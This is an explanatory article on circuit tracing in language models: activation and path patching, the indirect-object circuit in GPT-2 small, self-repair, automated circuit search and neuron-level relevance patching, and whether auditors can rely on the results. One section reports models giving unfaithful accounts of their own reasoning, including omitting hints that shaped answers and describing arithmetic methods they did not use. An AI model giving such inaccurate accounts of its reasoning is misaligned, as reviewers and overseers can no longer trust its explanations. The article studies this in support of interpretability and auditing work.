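# Circuit tracing in large language models, and whether reviewers can read the result

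## What is a circuit in a language model, and what would a reviewer need from one?

Circuit tracing is a family of methods for finding which internal parts of a language model produced a given output, and how each part affected the next. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Engineers choose a model's structure and training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers inside the model, and nobody writes down what those numbers do. Researchers trace circuits to try to work out some of what they do. A circuit is the small part of the model's computation that produces one behaviour, and researchers draw it as a diagram showing how its parts influence each other.

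Most people who can read circuit diagrams also make them. A reviewer is someone who has to judge a model's behaviour but has no training in interpretability, such as an auditor, a regulator or a doctor. Reviewers need more from a circuit than researchers do, and they need it explained in different words.

### The parts of a transformer

Today's chatbots run on transformers, a neural network design from 2017. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks, and produces new text one token at a time. It turns each incoming token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often a few dozen.

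The residual stream is the list at one token position as it changes from layer to layer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define it as a running sum:

rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

Here rᵢ is the stream after layer i, and r₀ is the list the token started with. The layer's attention heads add aᵢ, and its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) adds mᵢ. Because layers only add to the stream, what an early layer contributes stays available to every later one unless a later layer adds its opposite.

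An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. It computes weights that sum to 1 for every position up to and including the current one, takes a weighted average of what it extracts from those positions, and adds the result to the current stream. When nearly all the weight falls on one token, the head in effect copies from that token. Attention heads are the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions, so if a question mentions Dallas and the answer comes a few tokens later, some head must have brought information about Dallas forward. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a head in layer 3 can draw only on what the other positions contain at that same depth. It cannot use anything the model computes about Dallas in layer 10.

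The MLP works within a single position. It contains thousands of neurons, and each one takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function and so arrives at a single number, its activity. The model multiplies that activity by a fixed list of numbers belonging to the neuron and adds the result to the stream. In the standard form,

m = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where h is the stream, σ is the nonlinear function, the W's and b's are numbers set in training, and the entries of σ(W₁h + b₁) are the activities of the neurons. Some newer models, such as Meta's Llama 3, use a more elaborate formula, but there too each neuron ends up with one number. A neuron can stay near zero on most text and respond strongly to one kind of thing, such as Texan place names. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things instead, and for that reason some researchers trace learned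 features, the units of a second, sparse model that they train to stand in for the original's activity.

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard function then turns the scores into probabilities, and a lead of 3 points makes one token about twenty times as probable as another. Circuit tracing starts from the question of how much each head or neuron contributed to the score for "Austin", which makes sense to ask because the logits come from the stream and the stream is a sum.

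### Nodes, edges and two ways of interfering

Because contributions persist in the stream, any part can affect any later part, even many layers on. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) therefore describes the model as a graph. Its nodes are the parts, and an edge joins two nodes if the output of one can contribute to the other. A circuit is a sparse subgraph, made up of a few nodes and the edges between them, that researchers think is responsible for a particular behaviour.

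The size of the search depends on what counts as a node. The small models in Li and Subramani's main experiments have between 234 and 1,188 nodes if the nodes are attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if they are neurons. Arora and colleagues count a neuron at each token position as a separate node, so by their count these models would have several million nodes on a twenty-token prompt.

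A small example shows what an edge is. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes how two attention heads in a very small transformer continue the text A B C A B with C. The first head adds information about the preceding token to every position, so the position of C carries a trace of B. At the second B, a head in the next layer attends to the position with that trace and copies the token there, C. The edge runs from the earlier head to the later one, because without the trace the later head would have nothing to match with the second B.

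A circuit can describe a whole task or a single prompt. To find a task circuit, researchers average over many examples and look for parts that matter in general. For a single prompt, they draw an attribution graph, which scores each node and edge by how much of that output it accounts for. A reviewer examining a disputed decision needs the circuit for that prompt, while a regulator asking how a model handles loan applications needs something closer to a task circuit. Barez and colleagues note in the survey that, in both cases, most current methods explain why the model chose one specific token, and that behaviour unfolding over a long answer remains hard to trace.

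A diagram of influences is a hypothesis until someone tests it by intervening in the model. The simplest intervention is ablation, in which the researcher replaces a node's activity with zero, or with its average over many texts, and checks whether the behaviour survives. The average is often the safer choice, since zero may put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. Ablation can also make a part that contributes to the behaviour look idle, because another part may take over when it is removed.

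In steering, a researcher multiplies the activity of chosen neurons by a number α to see how the model's output changes. Setting α to 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the activity (ablation), 2 doubles it, and a negative value reverses it. If a group of neurons pushes the model towards naming capital cities, turning the group down should make capitals less likely without changing the rest of the sentence.

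Researchers can measure a circuit's completeness by ablating it and checking whether the behaviour disappears, and its faithfulness by ablating everything else and checking whether the behaviour remains.

### Two steps that nobody wrote down

A person asked "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" would reach the answer, Austin, in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. If a model simply replies "Austin", Texas appears in neither the question nor the reply.

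*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, considers two ways a model could complete nearly the same sentence. The model may take both steps internally, or its training may have included enough similar sentences for it to go straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin" without first identifying Texas. Both routes produce the same word, so the output alone cannot settle which one the model used.

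But the two explanations make different predictions about the inside of the model. If the model takes two steps, some of its parts should represent Texas. Dallas should influence those parts, they should influence Austin in turn, and the Texas step should come in an earlier layer than the Austin step. If we replace Texas with California in those parts, a model that takes two steps should answer Sacramento, while one that has memorised the pairing should still answer Austin. A model could also use both routes at once, in which case the question is how much each contributes. Arora and colleagues wrote 50 questions of this type for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, to look for the same steps across many cities.

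### Why not ask the model?

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer may not describe the computation it used, even though the explanation is easy to get and written in plain English. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how, its explanation was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. In the traced circuit, one path instead estimated the rough size of the sum while another found the last digit from a memorised table of one-digit additions, and the model then combined the two. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned the two skills. It learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to do arithmetic by whatever internal method training favoured, so the two need not agree.

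The same doubt hangs over chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, collect the evidence. In one experiment they describe, Chen and colleagues slipped an answer into the prompt as a hint. The models usually adopted it, often where they would otherwise have answered differently, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. People lean on these written accounts all the same. Of 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought, 21.7% relied on it as a true record of the model's reasoning, and among the 35 papers on medical AI the figure was 14. (GPT-4o did the sorting from excerpts, so the percentages are rough.)

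*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that an account can leave out a hint without being false, because any explanation in words compresses and shouldn't be expected to list every influence. This is a fair point, and it also applies to circuits, which leave out most of the model by design. But if the hint decided the answer, it is what the reviewer needed to know, and an account that omits it misleads about as much as a false one. The objection hardly applies to the Dallas question, since a one-word answer comes with no written reasoning to check.

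### What a reviewer would need

The most explicit statement of what circuits might do for non-specialists is *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a January 2026 research agenda by Barez from the Oxford AI Governance Initiative. It proposes a system that lets domain experts question a model about its behaviour, receive explanations in the terms of their own profession, and order corrections without knowing how the model works inside. In his running example, a general practitioner doubts a diagnosis the model suggested and asks for its reasons. A second language model, trained to interpret the first one's internal activity, would answer, and a software agent would choose the tracing and editing tools. If the doctor objected that an assumption did not fit this patient, the agent would change the model permanently. The full system does not exist yet; Barez calls it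 a proposal and breaks it into eight open research questions.

The agenda criticizes current explanations because researchers write them for one another. A doctor can't use a finding about two numbered neurons in layer 15 and the attention head that connects them. Barez wants the system to report instead that the patient's age, 72, raised the model's estimate of surgical risk, and that this outweighed the patient's good clinical signs. A doctor can dispute that explanation, but it also claims far more than the finding about neurons does, and each added claim could be wrong.

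A reviewer who relies on such a sentence therefore needs three separate things to be true.

A circuit has to describe the computation the model actually performed. Suppose a tracing method finds neurons for Texas in the Dallas example, but the model would have said "Austin" without them because it had memorised the answer. The two-step explanation is then false, even though the neurons are real and their label may be accurate. Ablation and steering can expose this kind of error, and neither requires human readers.

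The description has to say what the circuit does. Barez describes a neuron that activates on the words "patient age 72". It might respond to age, to risk factors of any kind, or to numbers above 50. One can test this with a young patient who has many risk factors and an old patient who has few. Without such a check, even a perfectly traced circuit can have the wrong label, and the reviewer can't tell. The size of the graphs makes this worse. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report in *Circuit Tracing* that an attribution graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges even after pruning, so a person or another model has to group and summarise the parts before anyone can read the result.

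The explanation must also improve the reader's judgement. In their survey, Barez and colleagues propose measuring this as the probability that people correctly predict the model's behaviour with the explanation, minus the probability that they do so without it. The agenda adds that experts should catch more of the model's errors without starting to reject its correct answers. Good tracing and labels don't guarantee either improvement. Barez and colleagues warn that an explanation clear to interpretability researchers may be opaque to domain experts. They also criticise the field for often showing how understandable its explanations are while paying less attention to whether they are true, which rewards persuasive explanations.

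Another of the agenda's medical examples shows how an explanation could fail at this last point. A patient with a cough feels out of breath after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. According to the imagined explanation, the model gave great weight to the cough and hardly any to the flight, and Barez offers jet lag as the more probable diagnosis that the model missed. But jet lag does not cause breathlessness. Breathlessness after a long flight is a well-known warning sign of a blood clot in the lung, which is an emergency. A doctor who accepted the explanation's framing could miss the clot and send the patient home, even if the explanation was readable and described the model's computation accurately.

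## How are the attention heads behind a behaviour found?

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it almost always ranks "Mary" above "John" as the next word. To find the heads responsible, researchers change the activity of one head at a time and measure how much the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" changes.

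### Activation patching

Activation patching compares two prompts that call for different answers. The sentence above can serve as the clean prompt. In the corrupted prompt Mary gives the drink, so the right ending becomes "John". The researcher tracks the logit difference, which here is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", through three runs of the model:

1. Run the clean prompt and store the output of every head. Suppose the logit difference is 3.
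2. Run the corrupted prompt. Suppose the difference is −3.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one head's output with the stored one from the clean run, and let everything after that head recompute. Suppose the difference is now −2.

The head's score is the share of the gap that it closes:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (−2 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 1/6

A score of 0 means the head made no difference to this contrast, and a score of 1 means the head alone restored the clean answer. The heads' scores need not add up to 1, because heads affect one another.

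Many researchers patch in the other direction. They copy a head's corrupted activity into the clean run, which measures what the model loses without that head's information. The two directions can give different results. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, restoring one head recovers the answer, but corrupting only one doesn't change it.

Patching detects only what differs between the two runs, so the choice of corrupted prompt also limits what an experiment can find. In the example, a head that carries the information "this sentence is about people" would score 0. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) replaces the second "John" with a third name instead of swapping the roles. This removes the repetition without pointing to the opposite answer.

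### Path patching

Activation patching tests whether a head affects the output, but a head can do so by many routes, and the test doesn't show which ones matter. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching, which tests one connection, or edge, at a time, from a sender head to a receiver. The receiver can be another head or the final output.

Researchers first run the original sentence and an altered one, and store the activations from both. They then rerun the original with every head frozen at its original output except the sender, which gets its output from the altered sentence, and record what the receiver would compute. In a last run on the original sentence, they insert the recorded value at the receiver and let everything after it recompute. If the logit difference falls, the edge from sender to receiver carried something the answer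 depended on.

A frozen head can't pass the change along, so the change can't reach the receiver through a third head. The MLPs are still recomputed, so an "edge" between two heads can include computation by the MLPs between them. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalised the method into a way to state and test which paths a behaviour depends on.

### The indirect-object circuit

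Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research used path patching to work out how GPT-2 small finishes sentences like the one about Mary and John. Linguists call Mary the indirect object, the person who receives something, so the task is called indirect object identification. The researchers filled fifteen sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the correct name higher than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Their altered sentences used three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated.

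The task needs several heads acting in sequence. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025), a model with a single head gave each name a probability of about one half, because one head could not both identify the correct name and copy it to the end. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found 26 heads in seven classes. The table lists them roughly in the order they act on the example sentence.

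| Class | Heads | Attends from → to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | "went" → first "John" | Mark "went" as the word after "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | second "John" → first "John" | Record that "John" has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | 4 | second "John" → "went" | Record the same thing by another route |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | final "to" → second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
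| Name mover heads | 3 | final "to" → "Mary" | Raise the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | final "to" → "Mary" | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | final "to" → one or both names, in most cases | Raise the score of "Mary" once the name movers are gone |

The researchers traced the chain backwards from the output. Path patching to the logits identified three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, that pushed the output strongly towards the correct name (the first number is the layer, and counting starts at zero). On average, these heads placed 59% of their attention on that name. To check whether they copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

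The researchers next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary". A head sets its attention by comparing a query, computed at the current position, with a key at each position it can attend to. By patching the edges into the name movers' queries, the researchers found four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8. They then replaced the output of these four heads with their output on sentences that reversed the repeated name, its position, or both. Reversing both changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now favoured "John" about as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". Reversing only the position gave −0.99, and reversing only the name gave 1.77. The S-inhibition heads thus mostly indicate where the first "John" is.

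The researchers then traced back one more step and found the duplicate token heads and the induction heads. An induction head works with a previous token head to continue A B C A B with C. After the second "John", this pair would normally predict "went", but here the S-inhibition heads use its output to locate the first "John", a role that a label based on the heads' usual behaviour would have missed.

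Wang and colleagues tested the finished circuit by replacing every head outside it with that head's average output on the three-name sentences. The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. But they left all the MLPs running, and the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, so the 26 heads alone don't account for the 87%. They also tested each head in the circuit by first removing a suitable set of the others, and found that removing the head as well changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

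The completeness test was stricter than ablating the circuit once. The test was to remove the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then check whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the removed heads were a random set or a whole class. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the two, nearly the whole logit difference, so the full model has ways of doing the task that the circuit lacks. A simpler circuit with no backup or negative heads was about as faithful as the full circuit, so a high faithfulness score is poor evidence that a circuit is complete.

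Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict that repeating both names would confuse the model, since it relies on spotting the repeated name. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives the drink, the model wrongly ranked "John" first 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Mentioning John again instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that the circuit is now so well known that GPT-5 can describe it when asked, which makes it a bad test for systems that describe circuits in words.

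### Heads that take over

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads now wrote "Mary" to the output, and the researchers named eight of them backup name movers. In a similar experiment, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026, *Conditional Co-Ablation*) reduced a logit difference of 2.57 by 0.28. When they ablated the backups too, the drop was 1.9 times the sum of the drops from ablating each head alone.

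Researchers call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by taking the amount a head adds directly to the correct token's logit and subtracting the amount that logit falls when they ablate the head. If a head adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair on ordinary text in several model families and sizes, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the ablation.

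Wang and colleagues suspected that this compensation comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a model and so encourages redundancy. But *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports the same compensation in models trained without dropout. Some of it is a side effect of how a transformer rescales the residual stream before computing the logits. If an ablation shrinks the stream, the rescaling enlarges whatever remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for up to about 30% of the compensation, though they consider the figure rough.

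Self-repair can also happen because a later component was already opposing the ablated head. Suppose a head adds 1 to the score of "Mary", and a later neuron responds to that head by subtracting 0.7. If we ablate the head, the neuron's subtraction disappears too, so the score drops by only 0.3. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this. They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge statements true or false, and reduced the key signal in steps until they had reversed it. Of the 81 downstream units they tested, 68 responded in proportion to the change, whereas a backup that switches on only when needed should do nothing at first and then respond abruptly. Of those 68 units, 52 counteracted the signal. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test also showed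 this counteracting behaviour.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads, one after another, from Pythia-410M, one of a family of open research models. The heads that had been suppressing the copied token almost stopped doing so, and at the same time the backup heads contributed more. This is good evidence against the view that backup heads sit idle until other heads are removed, though it may not cover every case.

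Ablating one head understates what it did and can miss a backup entirely. Gong and colleagues tested how well standard importance scores, computed on the intact model, could pick out the eight known backups. The best score ranked a backup above an ordinary head 66.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their own method ablates each candidate head twice, first in the intact model and then with the name movers removed, and ranks heads by how much larger the second effect is. This method ranked the backup higher 94.1% of the time, but it only works if the researcher already knows which main heads to remove.

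A sentence like "head 9.9 caused the answer" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that head 9.9 copied "Mary" to the output, which path patching supports. It could also mean that the model would have answered differently without head 9.9, which is false on most prompts, since removing all three name movers barely changes the result. Readers with no training in interpretability will probably assume the second meaning, because people usually talk about causes that way.

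A safer sentence would say what the researchers changed and what happened: "Head 9.9 directly raised the score of 'Mary'. Removing it and two similar heads cut the lead over 'John' by only 5%, because other heads took over." This doesn't imply that switching off the head will change the answer. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about this self-repair when the goal is to find a circuit, because a few heads usually matter far more than the rest. Partial repair therefore seldom hides an important head, although it may cause a borderline one to be wrongly included or left out.

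### Automated search

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the patching in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Their algorithm, ACDC, starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each node, it replaces the value carried by one incoming edge at a time with the value from a corrupted prompt. It then measures how far the model's predictions move, using KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. If the replacement increases the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, the algorithm permanently deletes the edge. The remaining edges make up the circuit.

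One test of ACDC used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should complete with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. On the indirect-object task, it took eight minutes on one A100 graphics processor and returned nine heads, all among Wang and colleagues' 26. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. ACDC must run the model at least once for every edge it tests, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of heads, so the computation required grows quickly in larger models.

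ACDC also missed the negative name movers unless Conmy and colleagues set the threshold very low, and then it added heads that nobody had documented. Although the search is automatic, its results depended on the researchers' choice of metric and threshold, and in one case on the order in which ACDC visited the edges.

Attribution patching replaces most of these experiments with an estimate. The gradient says how quickly the logit difference L would change if a head's activity a changed slightly. Multiplying it by the actual difference between the two prompts gives

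estimated effect ≈ (a_corrupted − a_clean) · ∂L/∂a

Activation patching needs one run per component per prompt, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out, so testing 144 heads on 100 prompts takes 14,400 runs. Attribution patching scores all the heads at once with two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt, according to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), so the same test takes 300 passes.

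The estimates are crude. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), an edge-by-edge version did better than ACDC overall, but its scores explained only 27% of the variation in real patching effects and were about twice as large as those effects. The gradient gives a straight-line estimate, while the true effect can level off as the activity moves further from its starting point. A later variant, EAP-IG, reduces this error by averaging gradients at several points between the two prompts. Such estimates help researchers choose which heads to examine, but they still have to patch those heads before calling them causes.

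### Other models and other wordings

Wang and colleagues did a preliminary analysis of GPT-2 medium, the next size up, and again found a few heads with a strong direct effect on the output. But some of these heads did not attend to the two names, so the explanation for GPT-2 small did not fully apply to the larger model.

Even models of the same size can differ. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, compared ten training runs of Pythia-160m that differed only in their random seed. All ten were 91 to 99% accurate on the indirect-object task. At the last token, they replaced the output of a few heads with those heads' output on a sentence with a different answer, and looked for the smallest set that made the model switch to that answer more than 90% of the time. The smallest set they found had one head in two runs, two heads in four, three heads in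 three and five heads in one. These heads cover only the last step of the chain, so the numbers are not comparable with Wang and colleagues' 26. In the run they followed most closely, the share of prompts on which the best single head switched the answer fell from 93% to 29%, while accuracy stayed above 94%.

He and colleagues saw the same thing in larger chatbots. In one model family, recalling a country's capital takes two heads in the version with 1.5 billion parameters and three in the versions with 0.5 and 3 billion. The patching methods work in models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, but the circuits they find do not transfer reliably from one model to another. A reviewer therefore shouldn't accept a circuit found in last year's model as an explanation of this year's, even if the two models have the same accuracy.

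Simpler mechanisms seem to generalise better, at least across kinds of text. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that four induction heads in the model OLMoE, identified on artificial sequences, also perform induction on web text. It also finds that model families rely on different attention patterns for multi-step tasks, including the indirect-object task.

Rewording the prompt can change a circuit too. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each indirect-object prompt, using fifteen wordings and both orders of the names. The circuits fell into two groups by name order in GPT-2 small, but grouped by wording in Pythia-160M. Head 9.9 copied the name in both GPT-2 groups, but received different information in each. If the sentence opens with "John and Mary", four heads mark Mary with a signal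 that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". If it opens with "Mary and John", that signal does not help, and the circuit uses more general cues. The wording of these labels is tentative because language models both wrote and graded them. Still, the comparison suggests that the 2022 circuit, found by averaging over both orders, combined two mechanisms in one diagram.

Larger models show a similar mixture of stability and change. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traces circuits in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B on prompts that ask them to rate text. Rewording the instruction changed the circuit about as much as retracing it on different examples. In one Qwen test, the original and reworded circuits shared 75% of their combined edges. In one reported case, also renaming the prompt's field labels reduced the overlap to between 39%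 and 56%.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a circuit that makes a verb agree with its subject. The circuit scored 83% on a test of whether it alone could control the verb, and between 81 and 88% after most rewordings, including extra adjectives and longer phrases. It stopped working when the researchers put an adverb after the object, as in "the keys to the cabinet usually". A reviewer who saw only the other tests would have had no reason to expect this failure.

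## How is a chain of neurons traced from output back to input?

Researchers can patch the 144 heads of GPT-2 small one at a time. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, so a twenty-token prompt gives about nine million candidates if each neuron is counted separately at each token. Running the model once per candidate to explain one word is impractical. Arora and colleagues instead score all the neurons with one backward pass, a calculation also used in training, which finds how a small change anywhere inside the model would affect a chosen number at the end.

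Attribution patching also uses a backward pass, but its straight-line estimates are crude. For the one prompt under study, Arora and colleagues instead replace the model with a version that gives exactly the same output but responds to changes in a simpler, mostly linear way, and they trace that version. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) presented the same method, relevance patching, at about the same time. Both teams took their rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining neural networks. Arora and colleagues were the first to apply RelP to individual neurons and the edges between them.

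### The target

A trace has to start from a single number. For their questions about state capitals, Arora and colleagues add up the five highest logits:

m = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃ + ℓ₄ + ℓ₅

Using the sum of the five logits as the target needs no corrupted prompt, which suits a reviewer who has one disputed output and no obvious alternative to compare it with. But the sum doesn't separate the reasons for "Austin" from the reasons for the other four tokens. A neuron that adds 1 to every logit changes no probabilities, yet it counts as contributing because it raises the sum by 5. This may be one reason Arora and colleagues had to exclude 12 neurons by hand. Those neurons appeared in the circuits for every dataset, at many token positions, so they didn't help explain any particular answer.

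A logit difference would cancel whatever the two answers share. Arora and colleagues use one in their grammar tests, where "is" is a natural alternative to "are".

### Making the model linear for one prompt

Next, the researchers hold three quantities constant:

| Operation | Formula | Held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, which rescales the stream before a block reads it | x / √(average of x² + ε) | the square root |
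| SiLU, the nonlinear function in Llama's neurons | x · σ(x) | σ(x), a number between 0 and 1 |
| Attention | Σₖ Aₖvₖ | the attention weights Aₖ |

(ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and vₖ is what the head extracts from position k.)

The model first processes the prompt as usual, so all three have their true values. The backward pass then treats them as fixed numbers, which researchers call freezing.

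Freezing σ makes the contribution attributed to the input of SiLU, x·σ(x), equal the output. For an input of 2, σ(2) is 0.8808 and the output is 1.76. With σ frozen, the slope is 0.8808, and multiplying it by the input gives exactly the output. The true slope at that point is 1.09, which gives 2.18, about a quarter too much. The true slope does worse near an input of −1.28, where the curve reaches its lowest point. The output there is −0.28 but the slope is zero, so none of the output would be attributed to the input.

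### One neuron worked by hand

Freezing leaves one operation that is not linear. A neuron in Llama multiplies two numbers, a gate g and an up-value u, each of them a weighted sum of the entries in the stream:

a = g · σ(g) · u

Suppose the gate is 2 and the up-value is 3. The neuron's activity is then 0.8808 × 2 × 3 = 5.285. If each unit of activity adds 0.4 to the target, the neuron contributes 5.285 × 0.4 = 2.114.

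To trace further back, we have to divide the 2.114 between the gate and the up-value. The target's slope with respect to the gate is 0.8808 × 3 × 0.4 = 1.057, and multiplying by the gate's value of 2 gives 2.114. The same calculation for the up-value also gives 2.114. Each branch therefore receives the full amount, and the total doubles to 4.228. It would double again at every earlier MLP, so a route through ten MLPs would look 1,024 times as important as it is.

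The half rule cuts both slopes in half, so each branch gets 1.057 and the total is 2.114 again. Arora and colleagues prove that with this rule the scores passing back through each layer always add up to the target.

An equal split is still a convention. The neuron would output zero if either the gate or the up-value were zero, so each is necessary for the whole 2.114. There is some justification for a half, though. If both numbers increase together from zero to their full values, with σ still frozen, the slope with respect to the gate grows steadily from zero to 1.057, and its average is exactly half of that.

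### From scores to a list of neurons

One backward pass supplies the slope of the target with respect to every neuron at every position. The score of neuron v is its activity times that slope:

score(v) = aᵥ · ∂m/∂aᵥ

The slope comes from the frozen model. In effect, the score compares the neuron's actual activity with zero activity. When the researchers have a second prompt, they replace aᵥ with the difference in the neuron's activity between the two prompts, as in attribution patching.

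Arora and colleagues then keep the neurons whose score is at least 0.5% of the target. If the target is 100, the cutoff is 0.5, so they keep the neuron in the example, which scores 2.114. A neuron with the same slope and an activity of 1 would score 0.4 and be dropped. The cutoff they chose can hide an effect spread thinly over many neurons, because even a thousand neurons scoring 0.4 each would all be dropped.

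The printed formula for the cutoff would also drop every neuron with a negative score, however large. Yet the tables for addition problems list neurons that lower the target, so in practice the method probably compares absolute values. This matters to a reviewer because evidence that lowered the target may be as important as evidence that raised it.

One also cannot add up the scores of a whole circuit, because when an early neuron acts on the output through a later one, both get credit for the same effect. On the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed the cutoff of 0.5% of the target, so their scores add up to more than 128%. The scores add up to 100% of the target only across a complete slice of the model at one depth. If three neurons score 2% each, they may not account for 6% of the answer, since all three scores could count the same 2%.

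### Edges

To connect the neurons, Arora and colleagues repeat the calculation with a neuron t as the target instead of the logits. The effect of an earlier neuron s on t is

effect(s → t) = aₛ · ∂aₜ/∂aₛ

They then convert this to a share of the final output, which they call the attribution flow:

flow(s → t) = effect(s → t) / aₜ · score(t)

Suppose s has an activity of 3, and each unit of that activity raises the neuron from the earlier example by 0.44. The effect is 1.32, a quarter of that neuron's activity of 5.28, so the flow is a quarter of its score, or 0.53. Dividing by aₜ also works when activity is negative, as it can be for neurons in Llama. If t has an activity of −4 and s contributes −1, s still gets a quarter of the credit.

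To compute the edges, the researchers also block the backward pass at every MLP between s and t, so that each edge leaves out any influence that passes through a third neuron. In the Dallas example, suppose a neuron for Dallas excites a neuron for Texas, which excites a neuron for Austin. Without the block, the graph would also contain a direct edge from Dallas to Austin, and the two-step calculation would look partly like a memorised shortcut. With the block, an edge from Dallas to Austin means that some influence bypassed the other neurons.

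Blocking also improves the circuits. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons on grammar tasks, which gives up to 500,000 possible edges for each sentence, and removed the weakest edges. Circuits whose edges were calculated with blocking did better than those calculated without it or with integrated gradients, an older method. The circuits made with blocking kept over 80% of the behaviour with about 100,000 edges, which is still too many for a person to read in a diagram. The paper describes that as 10% of the candidates, but it is at least 20% of the paper's own maximum of 500,000.

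Edges also take more computation than nodes. One backward pass scores every neuron's contribution to the output, but scoring edges requires a separate pass for each receiving neuron. Arora and colleagues run these passes one after another, which they say uses the hardware inefficiently.

Attention heads are not nodes in this graph. An edge from a neuron at the word "Dallas" to one at the last token adds up all the routes through the heads, so it does not show which heads were involved.

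### Other ways to score neurons

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, handles curved functions by averaging slopes. In the version that Arora and colleagues use as their main comparison, researchers set a neuron to 10%, 20%, and so on up to 100% of its activity, and measure the slope of the target at each step. The score is the neuron's activity times the average slope. On a linear function, every slope is the same, so one measurement is enough, and integrated gradients and RelP give identical scores.

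On real models, the ten steps of integrated gradients require ten backward passes, compared with one for RelP, and the average is still an estimate that can be noisy in deep models. The method was designed to score a model's inputs. When researchers apply it to internal parts, they must choose whether to scale the part itself or the prompt, and papers differ on this. On the grammar tasks, RelP found smaller circuits than integrated gradients for the same faithfulness in almost every comparison. The main exception was learned features in the residual stream.

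Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP more directly by comparing its scores with the effects of real patching, using 100 pairs of indirect-object sentences and eight models. In GPT-2 Large, attribution patching's scores for the MLP outputs had almost no correlation with the real effects (0.006), while RelP's had a correlation of 0.956. But this result comes from one task with three sentence templates, and the scores were for the combined output of each MLP, not for single neurons.

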